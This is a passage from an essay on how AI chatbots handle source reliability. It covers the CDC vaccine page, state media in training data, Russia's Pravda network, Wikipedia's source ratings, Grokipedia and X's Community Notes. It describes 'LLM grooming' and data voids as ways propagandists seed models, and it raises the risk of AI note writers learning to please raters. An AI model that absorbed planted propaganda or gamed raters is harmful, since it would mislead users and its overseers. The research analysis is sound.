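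Trust in the CDC is no longer high. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that in a survey after the rewrite, 16 percent of respondents were very confident that the CDC provides trustworthy information on vaccine safety, and another 36 percent were somewhat confident. More people would take the American Medical Association's advice than the CDC's, so a developer who defers to the CDC can't claim to be following the public's preferred expert.

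### Four proposed remedies

Relying on several authorities protects well against the capture of any one of them. A chatbot that consulted the American Academy of Pediatrics as well as the CDC would have found the contradiction on the first day. It could also have used the WHO, whose vaccine safety committee reexamined the question in December 2025 and reaffirmed that there is no link.

Consulting more than one authority helps less against honest error, because authorities often share assumptions. In the spring of 2020 the CDC also emphasised droplets, so a chatbot that consulted both the CDC and the WHO would have made the same mistake with more apparent support. And on some questions the user needs one answer. The Academy and the CDC used to coordinate their childhood vaccine schedules but now publish conflicting ones, as CHOC, a Californian children's hospital, explains to parents. Parents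 shown both schedules by a chatbot would still have to choose which to follow.

Citing the underlying studies may not be a stronger safeguard, since the CDC's new page is full of citations. It cites a study that found three times the risk of parent-reported autism in newborns given the hepatitis B vaccine. The study's publisher retracted it in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws in its methods. The CDC edited the page in July but left the study in, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The study was still on the page in September.

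The page also mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk from the aluminium in vaccines. From the supplementary figures, the CDC then picks out a 67 percent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram in children born between 2007 and 2018. Anyone who searches enough subgroups will find some alarming numbers by chance. A support check, which tests whether a cited text backs the statement attached to it, could pass that sentence, because the number may well be in the figure. The check would also need to look for retractions and the study's main result. Citations let outsiders catch such problems, as NOTUS did, but most parents won't check them.

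Dating each statement would have helped with Covid-19. A reader who sees "As of March 2020, the WHO says the virus is not airborne" can tell that the advice may change, and a system that prefers newer advice would eventually have picked up the correction. With the CDC page, the same preference selects the worse text. Dates are more useful there if the system also keeps old versions, because it could then report that the CDC reversed its position in November 2025 without citing new research, which ought to make a reader suspicious.

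The remaining option is to flag disagreement, which is right for questions that really are open, such as the origin of the virus in 2021. On vaccines and autism, though, a bare notice that experts disagree would have much the same effect as the CDC's new text. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of Böhm's co-authors, told the University of Copenhagen that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". *Contradictions in Context* (2025), which draws on Australian medicine leaflets and research articles, treats contradictions as a challenge for medical retrieval in general. Testing how a system handles conflicts within an approved collection is a separate problem.

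Warning the model about a source's slant may not help either. In *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG*, prompts that described the slant of the retrieved articles made the answers follow it more closely. The prompts may have made the slant clearer without telling the model to resist it, but a developer who adds such labels should test their effect.

A better flag would include how strong the evidence is on each side. The chatbot could tell a parent that the CDC now questions on its page whether vaccines are free of any link to autism, that the health secretary ordered the change, and that more than 40 good studies have found no link. The chatbot needs access to sources other than the CDC to write that.

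## The open web and state-controlled media

A chatbot with no approved list of sources can use pages that contradict the CDC, as well as Russia's RT, China's Xinhua, and the many pages that copy them. Governments that control their press produce a good deal of the text on the web, and under an open policy a model can be trained on that text or retrieve it without anyone's approval.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how state-controlled media affects language models. It describes how governments can influence models indirectly. When a government censors its newspapers, it changes what text is available in the country's language, and therefore what a model can learn from, even if no official has considered chatbots.

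### Six studies of training data

The team began with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news and many outlets carry the same wording. They compared these scripts, and articles from the party's app Xuexi Qiangguo, with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences with the state material to count as matches. That is roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia, and the rate rose to 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions.

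AI companies seldom disclose their training data, so the team tested whether commercial models had memorised text from state media. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, explains the method. The team gave each model the first half of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from ordinary web pages, and had it continue them. The models came close to the real ending for 3 to 10 percent of the state media phrases, at least as often as for the ordinary ones. They had probably learned from state media text, but the test can't show whether it affected their answers about politics.

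Only the experiment on Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, can show causation. The researchers further trained copies of the model on either scripted news, other state media or general Chinese web text, then asked them about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics and compared each answer with the original model's. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that after training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer in roughly 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. Other state media had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest.

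One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, and the retrained model answered that "China is a democratic country". Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than others do. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but the 80 percent figure is not an estimate of how far it has shifted ChatGPT.

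Two more studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the result was close to chance. Because the wording of their questions might have caused the gap, the researchers repeated the comparison with real users' questions from the WildChat collection and Chinese question-and-answer sites, and still found a gap.

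The last study, *Cross-National Audit*, covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. It asked about 135 questions per country, each once in English and once in the local language, and another model judged which answer was more favorable to those in power. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the local-language answer was the more favorable one. For countries with the freest press, there was little difference between the two languages.

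These comparisons between languages are correlations. Countries with an unfree press differ from free ones in other ways, such as how much text exists in their languages and how carefully developers test models in them. A more favourable answer also isn't necessarily less accurate, since the English answer may itself be slanted. Waight and colleagues argue from the six studies together that state media text is in the training data, that models have memorised some of it, that it can change a model's answers, and that answers differ between languages as this would predict. Their case is strong, but no single study shows that state media causes the gap in a commercial model.

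At least one result is the opposite of what training data alone would predict. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found DeepSeek 40 percentage points more biased in English than in Chinese. The paper suggests that someone may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. DeepSeek also has to follow China's rules for domestic models, so its answers don't show the effect of the open web alone.

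### What changed with newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3, which their makers had almost entirely retired by the time the paper appeared. The team therefore reran the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The pattern held, with every newer model more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across China and the other 37 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

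The newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, but the test had become easier. They could write up to 256 tokens (word fragments) instead of 64, a match anywhere in that text counted, and a system prompt instructed them to continue the phrase without comment. The updated country audit also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, which the original did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent, so DeepSeek's score covers only the two-thirds of questions it answered.

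Good Authority reports no evidence that governments set out to influence models in this way. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the researchers worry governments will now start trying to.

### The Pravda network

Some Russian propagandists already appear to be targeting chatbots. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites, some 40 of them in Russian with addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. It republishes state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network's real audience seemed to be chatbots. Targeting them this way is now known as LLM grooming.

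The following month NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the stories 33 percent of the time. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

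In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found far less support for false claims. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers they collected, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of those used the site to back the claim.

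NewsGuard had asked only about stories that the Pravda network had spread, such as the claim that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions, added three about broad claims that major outlets had already debunked, and wrote five about details found only on Pravda sites, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The broad questions produced no Pravda citations, NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the questions about details found only on Pravda sites produced 20.

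This difference in questions can't explain the whole gap between the two results. Ten of the 13 questions were the kind that should have helped the network, but even if all 21 bad answers came from those ten, the rate would be under 7 percent, far below 33 percent. The later study also covered fewer chatbots, and their makers had reason to fix the problem after nearly seven weeks of bad publicity. NewsGuard may also have asked more leading questions. Alyukov and colleagues complain that it designed prompts to evade safety filters and didn't publish the full set. They also complain that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it, but this fits less well with the breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, which separately lists 48.2 percent of answers as having identified the disinformation.

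The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. For example, newspapers won't have written about a laboratory in Armenia that doesn't exist, so a search for it will return the pages that made it up. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of questions. But a network that copies everything can fill the gaps without aiming at them, and on popular subjects other pages outnumber it. According to Ridl, an online journal about Russia, the two sets of findings don't contradict each other. That seems right, since the network supplied the false pages and the chatbot cited them because it lacked reliable ones.

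The Pravda sites may matter less than their fame suggests. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Eighteen percent cited sources that he attributes to the Russian state, but only two links went to the Pravda network. The share of answers citing such sources rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 24 percent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

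### Conflicting results from 2026

Newer tests have produced equally conflicting results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) used 30 questions that NPR had developed with NewsGuard, based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. It concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

Researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit posing as a human rights group (Euronews, 2026). Their report, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), covers 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 percent rebutted them (InternetUA, *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки*, 2026).

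The worst figures come from a test limited to data voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and found that about 70 percent repeated a contested or false claim, including answers that named the source and doubted it. Claude presented the claim as true in roughly a fifth of all its answers (28 percent of those that repeated it), and Mistral in roughly a third (48 percent of those that repeated it).

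One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. GDI asked Mistral eight times and got answers ranging from a flat yes to a reply that there was no evidence. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Where independent reporting is lacking, that is about as good an answer as a reader can expect.

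So a chatbot can do well on stories that fact-checkers have covered and badly on questions about a village that no reporter has visited. None of these tests measures how often ordinary users ask about such places.

### How an open policy can favour one side

An open policy admits all sources but doesn't give them equal weight. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open training dataset, for pages from state-funded or state-run media. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate government-controlled outlets from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025.

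Only part of this rise came from controlled outlets publishing more. Their pages more than doubled around 2016, but the jump after mid-2024 happened mostly because independent publishers began blocking the programs that collect web pages. Publishers may have good reasons to block them, including wanting to be paid, whereas a propaganda ministry wants its text copied. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year, but with the 2022 labels the rise is still from 33 to 82 percent.

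State media of both kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. The share is higher in some smaller languages, which have less other text. State media supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages, and controlled outlets account for more than half of the state media pages in both languages.

Repeated articles also carry more weight in training. The whole collection contains 118 million articles, or 58 million without the copies that recur from one crawl to the next. A model trained on all of it could process the same article several times.

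The volume of articles also determines which topics are covered from both sides. Li and colleagues compared English articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. Of 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 contained statements only from the Russian side. Including Ukraine's private newspapers would narrow that gap, but a model that drew on these two collections in proportion to their size would use about 50 Russian articles for every Ukrainian one.

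Balancing rival governments' media against each other only partly solves the problem, because a collection can contain every government's view and very little evidence. Li and colleagues also gave four older models, including GPT-4o, state media to consult on 251 disputed territories. The models' answers varied less between languages when they could consult all the claimants' media together than when each language had only one country's media, but the pooled propaganda also produced the lowest accuracy. The study measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which is itself open to argument on borders.

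### Remedies without a central list

The obvious remedy is an official blocklist, and the European Union's 2022 block on RT and Sputnik is a form of one. Yet Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Better enforcement might not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites almost disappeared from its search results, but Claude's rate of agreement with the claims being tested didn't clearly change. The comparison covered only 34 matched pairs of answers, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

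Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) recommends disclosing training sources, which would let outsiders examine commercial models as these researchers examined open datasets. But a list of websites would miss much of the state's text, because newspapers, apps and ordinary pages recirculate it. Waight and colleagues found their 3.1 million documents by comparing wording, which requires the text itself. Disclosure would also only reveal an imbalance, and somebody would still have to correct it.

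A developer could correct for state-controlled media in training data by giving independent outlets more weight. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a blunt version, which removes domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filters Russian-language text by topic. A finer version could use State Media Monitor's seven levels of control, which reflect funding, ownership and editorial control. Either way, somebody has to rate the outlets, and if every developer adopted the same ratings, they would amount to centralised approval. Ratings can also change abruptly. In 2025 the Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled, which changed the rating of 58 percent of the English-language pages from American state media. Independent outlets can also be wrong, and there may not be enough independent text in Uyghur to offset the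 state-controlled text.

Visible citations address a different problem, which Brandon Stewart, one of the paper's authors, described to Princeton SPIA as separating "the message from the messenger". A reader who sees that a claim comes from RT can discount it. However, what a model learned in training comes without citations, and Claude's searches in GDI's test sometimes produced none either. A citation can also obscure the original source. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited, alongside reputable sources on war crimes, an RT article reposted by an Azerbaijani website. Few readers would have recognised it as RT's.

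Letting users choose their sources avoids the need for a central judge. Google's Preferred Sources, launched in 2025, lets people pick outlets that then appear more often among the top news stories in their search results. Other outlets still appear. But people who never open the settings get the default, and those who do may pick outlets they already agree with. The wording of a question can already tilt a chatbot's sources towards the views of the person asking, and a list of favourites could tilt them further. Preferences also cannot fill a data void. Someone who chose the BBC and Reuters and then asked about Volnoye would still depend on whoever had written about it.

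## Ratings made by volunteers: Wikipedia's source list and Community Notes

Google's Preferred Sources affects only the person who sets it. The volunteers who rate sources for Wikipedia and corrections on the social network X make decisions that affect every reader, without a central office. Wikipedia's editors argue in public until they reach a rough agreement. On X, Community Notes contributors vote on corrections, and a published formula determines which ones to show.

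### How Wikipedia rates a source

English Wikipedia's perennial sources list dates from 2018. It summarises editors' repeated debates about newspapers, websites and organisations, and sorts these sources into five categories. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) counts the web domains in each category as of March 2023.

| Rating | What it means for an editor | Domains |
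|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Can normally cite it within its areas of expertise | 184 |
| No consensus | Has to judge each use separately | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Should normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about a living person | 178 |
| Deprecated | Generally must not cite it, and may get a warning for trying | 125 |
| Blacklisted | Cannot save the link without a special exception | 569 |

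According to the list's own page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a source normally needs two significant discussions, or one formal request for comment on a public noticeboard, to be listed. A discussion can count as significant with as few as two participants, so in principle four comments could produce an entry. Editors look for a reputation for fact-checking and correcting errors, which gives an advantage to outlets that follow a professional editorial code.

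Anyone who disagrees with a rating can start a new discussion, preferably with new evidence. The outcome of a formal request for comment stands until a newer request overturns it, and editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen the question as disruptive. After four years without discussion, the list marks a rating as stale, but editors generally keep following it.

Formally, the list is an information page, which ranks below Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, and is neither a whitelist nor a ban. Johnson, Liou and colleagues, most of whom work for Wikipedia's host, the Wikimedia Foundation, stress in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) that editors judge sources in context. A newspaper with a good rating for politics may be a poor source on philosophy, and medical claims need stronger sources than a newspaper. Editors can still cite a deprecated outlet for uncontroversial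 facts about the outlet itself. A source's absence from the list implies nothing about its quality.

Blacklisting comes closest to a ban, but editors use it mainly against spam, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Deprecation also works rather like a ban in practice. An editor who cites a deprecated source can dismiss the warning, but the software then tags the edit, so others can easily find and remove it.

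### The Anti-Defamation League's change of rating

In May 2024 the list still rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally reliable, including on hate groups and extremism. The entry was based on a 2020 request for comment and mentioned that some editors considered the ADL biased on Israel and the Palestinians.

Editors had already opened a new request that April. About 120 took part over two months and considered three subjects separately: the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and the ADL's database of hate symbols. In June they downgraded the ADL to generally unreliable on the conflict. They still considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism weren't involved, and they accepted the database as evidence that a symbol exists but not as a source for its history. An administrator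 who assessed the debate wrote that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it.

The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in such decisions, so the ADL had nobody in charge to appeal to. Unlike a publisher excluded under China's standard, the ADL could read every argument against it, but changing the result would take another debate among the same volunteers.

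Wikipedia editors sometimes undo their own mistakes. They blacklisted 112 Ukraine, a television channel, after a 2019 debate about Russian disinformation. In 2020 someone pointed out that the debate had never explicitly discussed the channel, so editors reversed the blacklisting and rated the channel "generally unreliable" instead.

### Why the ratings matter to AI

Developers train language models on Wikipedia, which is large and free to reuse. A source's rating affects which citations stay in an article and, to some extent, which claims do. Developers who train on Wikipedia therefore adopt the results of the editors' debates about sources without having taken part in them. Those results also affect a chatbot's answers when it retrieves a Wikipedia article, although a chatbot with access to the whole web can still retrieve pages directly from an outlet that the editors have deprecated.

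Wikipedia also serves as a standard for judging whether answers are correct. The study of disputed territories in the previous section used it this way, and so do many automated fact-checking datasets. *The Right-Wing Attack on Wikipedia* (DiResta, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, argues that conservatives are trying to displace Wikipedia because it is widely used in AI training.

### Does the list keep bad sources out?

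The best evidence that it does comes from Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. Before the list existed, 0.95 percent of articles cited at least one source that editors later deprecated or blacklisted. By March 2022 the share had fallen to 0.17 percent. Over the same period, the share of articles citing any of 791 dubious sites on a list compiled outside Wikipedia stayed at 0.65 percent.

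That comparison suggests that the list made a difference. If editors had become more careful about everything, citations to sources on the outside list should have fallen too. The effect was also narrow, since editors mostly removed citations to sources they had discussed. After a source received one of the two lowest ratings, the median time a citation to it survived fell by more than two-thirds. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because editors tend to discuss a source when they are already unhappy with it. Three of the researchers worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, but they published their data.

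The procedure also struggles with scale, because volunteers can't debate every site when there are thousands. The French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated, and LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them.

Most language editions don't have a list. D'Ignazi and colleagues found lists in 12 other languages, all much shorter than the English one, and a source considered unreliable in one edition often remains in use in another. They trained a model to predict the English ratings from editing behaviour alone, and how long a domain stays in articles was one of the best predictors. The model could help smaller editions find sources worth discussing. But it was trained on the English editors' judgments, so using it in other editions would also spread any slant in those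 judgments.

### Slant and reliability

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, looked for political slant in 29.3 million citations from May 2020. They scored each news outlet by the politics of its Facebook followers, from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). The average citation scored −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The lean appeared in every broad subject, though sport had more conservative-leaning citations than most.

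The headline number of citations is a little misleading, because most of them don't go to news outlets and only 4.9 million received a political score. That score measures the politics of an outlet's readers, who may be more liberal than its reporting. The study also can't show that the list caused the lean, because it measures which sources editors cite but not their reasons for citing them.

In February 2025, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, compared Wikipedia's ratings with the political labels that AllSides, a company that rates media bias, gives to news outlets. AllSides labels the Center itself "Right". Wikipedia's editors had rated none of the 29 right-leaning outlets "generally reliable". They had rated 22 of them generally unreliable or worse and had reached no consensus on five (AllSides' summary of the study doesn't account for the other two). They had rated 84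 percent of the left-leaning outlets generally reliable.

The gap is very large, but MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Center, overstates it by calling all the right-leaning outlets "effectively blacklisted". Editors can still cite a source when there is no consensus on its reliability. The result also depends on who classifies the outlets' politics. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an essay at least as critical of Wikipedia, counts the Wall Street Journal as a conservative outlet with a good rating. Editors also rate Britain's conservative Daily Telegraph as reliable, and they have deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats.

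The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) replies to the Center that the claim that Wikipedia prefers left-leaning sources isn't entirely baseless, but dismisses the study as a cursory look at the list. More importantly, reliability and political leaning may be correlated. If right-leaning American outlets publish more false stories, or correct fewer of them, then fair editors would give them worse ratings. The Center's comparison therefore can't show whether the ratings reflect the editors' bias or the outlets' reliability.

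Yang and Colavizza tried to separate political lean from reliability by adding reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, and the liberal lean remained. This is evidence that reliability doesn't fully explain the lean, but only 3.0 million citations had both scores, and the reliability ratings are themselves judgments. It is also unclear what share of citations a neutral encyclopedia would give to liberal outlets, which depends on how much usable reporting each side publishes.

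Better evidence would start with matched outlets. The critical essay suggests one pair, the New York Post, a right-leaning tabloid that editors rate as unreliable, and the New York Daily News, a left-leaning tabloid they rate as reliable. Researchers could draw articles from both at random, remove the papers' names, and have a politically mixed panel check the facts and look for corrections. The difference in ratings would be hard to defend if the two papers made equally many errors and corrected them equally often, but the editors would have a good answer to the criticism if the Post did much worse. Random sampling matters because editors debating an outlet on a noticeboard tend to cite its most memorable failures.

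### Grokipedia

Elon Musk, who considers Wikipedia biased, launched a rival called Grokipedia in October 2025. Its text comes from xAI's model Grok, so one company controls both the writing and the source policy. At launch it had 885,279 articles, about an eighth as many as English Wikipedia.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles. About 56 percent carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. The rest differed more and were usually much longer. Much of Grokipedia therefore inherited Wikipedia's choices, presumably including some of the bias that Musk complains about.

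The citations had changed more than the text. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 12.7 percent of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7 percent on Grokipedia, while generally unreliable sources made up 2.9 percent on Wikipedia and 5.4 percent on Grokipedia. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

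Wikipedia's own list is hardly a fair test of a rival, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar result when they used scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Domains with good scores received 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

Studies differ on whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia relies more on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matched pairs of articles and found that academic work and news both made up a smaller share on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. This held for Wikipedia's 1,000 most-revised articles and again, in September 2026, for 200 articles on core topics. Classifying citations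 seems the better method here, because a list of top domains misses sources that articles cite only occasionally.

Grokipedia also gives outsiders less to examine. At launch, the articles adapted from Wikipedia had a public log of Grok's edits, but there was none for the other articles, which had the most dubious sources. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

### The Community Notes formula

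Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. X looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, rather than using a simple majority vote, which would let the larger political camp decide the outcome.

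The software predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean, a baseline for all ratings. The rater term i_u is higher for people who tend to rate all notes as helpful. The note term i_n measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The viewpoint scores f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The software calculates these scores from who agreed with whom in the past, without any data on who is on the left or right, and in practice the scores match political leaning fairly closely.

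The software chooses the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for the rater and note terms and 0.03 for the viewpoint scores. Because the penalty on viewpoint scores is smaller, a note's own term stays low when a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked the note. X shows a note if that term reaches 0.40 and rates it unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden from ordinary readers.

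Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen of them have a viewpoint score of −1, and four have a score of +1. To keep the sums simple, let the overall mean be 0.2 and every rater term be zero, and ignore the penalty.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 16 | 16 (average 1) | 12 (average 0.75) |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 4 | 0 (average 0) | 3 (average 0.75) |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 80% | 75% |
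| Note's viewpoint score | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly. For Note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75 for everyone. Note A has more support overall, but most of that support comes from its viewpoint. Another hundred favorable ratings from the larger camp would leave Note A's term at 0.30.

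This rule makes it hard for one side to take over the system by recruiting more voters. If Wikipedia's editors used something similar, a bad rating for the New York Post would need support from people who usually disagree about politics, which would be a strong answer to the Media Research Center. But editors would probably fail to reach consensus on many more sources.

The formula contains no term for truth. An accurate note on the evidence about vaccines and autism would stay hidden if one camp rejected it, and a false note would appear if both camps liked it. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X also limits the viewpoint scale to one dimension to avoid fitting the data too closely. A dispute that splits people along another line may therefore look like ordinary disagreement about quality.

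X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can at least check the calculations, which they couldn't do for America.gov's refusals. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced 99.7 percent of the notes' statuses.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The notes that researchers have checked were mostly accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme for X's owner, SpaceXAI, cite an outside study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). The study found that 97 percent of the notes were entirely accurate. That is impressive for a subject on which official sources have made mistakes, though volunteers can cite a large scientific literature on vaccines, which many political disputes lack.

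The notes also affect what people share. One of the studies that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. Volunteers' notes often build on the work of professional fact-checkers, especially for claims that have circulated before. Yet Meta ended its American fact-checking partnerships when it introduced its own version of Community Notes.

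The main weakness of Community Notes is coverage. Only 10.4 percent of notes by human writers are rated helpful, even after excluding most of the notes with very few ratings. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. Someone also has to notice each post, research it and write a correction, while the post keeps spreading.

### AI writers and human raters

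In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that AI models write notes alongside people but that only people rate the notes. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. Anyone can now run an AI writer, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before people see its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. A writer with a net success rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500.

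By September 2026, X was showing 86 percent more notes a day than it had a year earlier. More than half of the shown notes (52 percent in June) came from the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built using Grok models. It is fairly quick, and was first 60 percent of the time when someone else also proposed a note on the same post. But the typical post was already about three hours old when it reached the largest feed available to AI writers, and about ten hours old when it reached the smallest.

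AI and human writers mostly propose notes on different posts. Among posts with a shown note, 42 percent had proposals only from AI, and 30 percent had proposals only from human writers. X is also testing collaborative notes. An AI drafts the note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it until the note reaches a stable helpful status or two weeks have passed, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

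In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer submitted to X over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. But X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The AI usually had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The formula's penalty holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18).

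Both evaluations measure success by ratings, which is a problem if a writer learns to please raters. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful. Another model uses the early ratings from each camp to delete notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Raters say AI notes use more neutral language and cite better sources, which may well mean the notes are better. But a well-written false note would appeal just as much to anyone who didn't open its links.

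The supply of notes is also becoming concentrated. The company whose model writes Grokipedia now writes most of the corrections that X displays, although here outsiders can vote them down and enter rival writers. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the trial stage, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 of those are still active, including some that belong to the Community Writer itself.

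## Broadcasting rules and editorial standards

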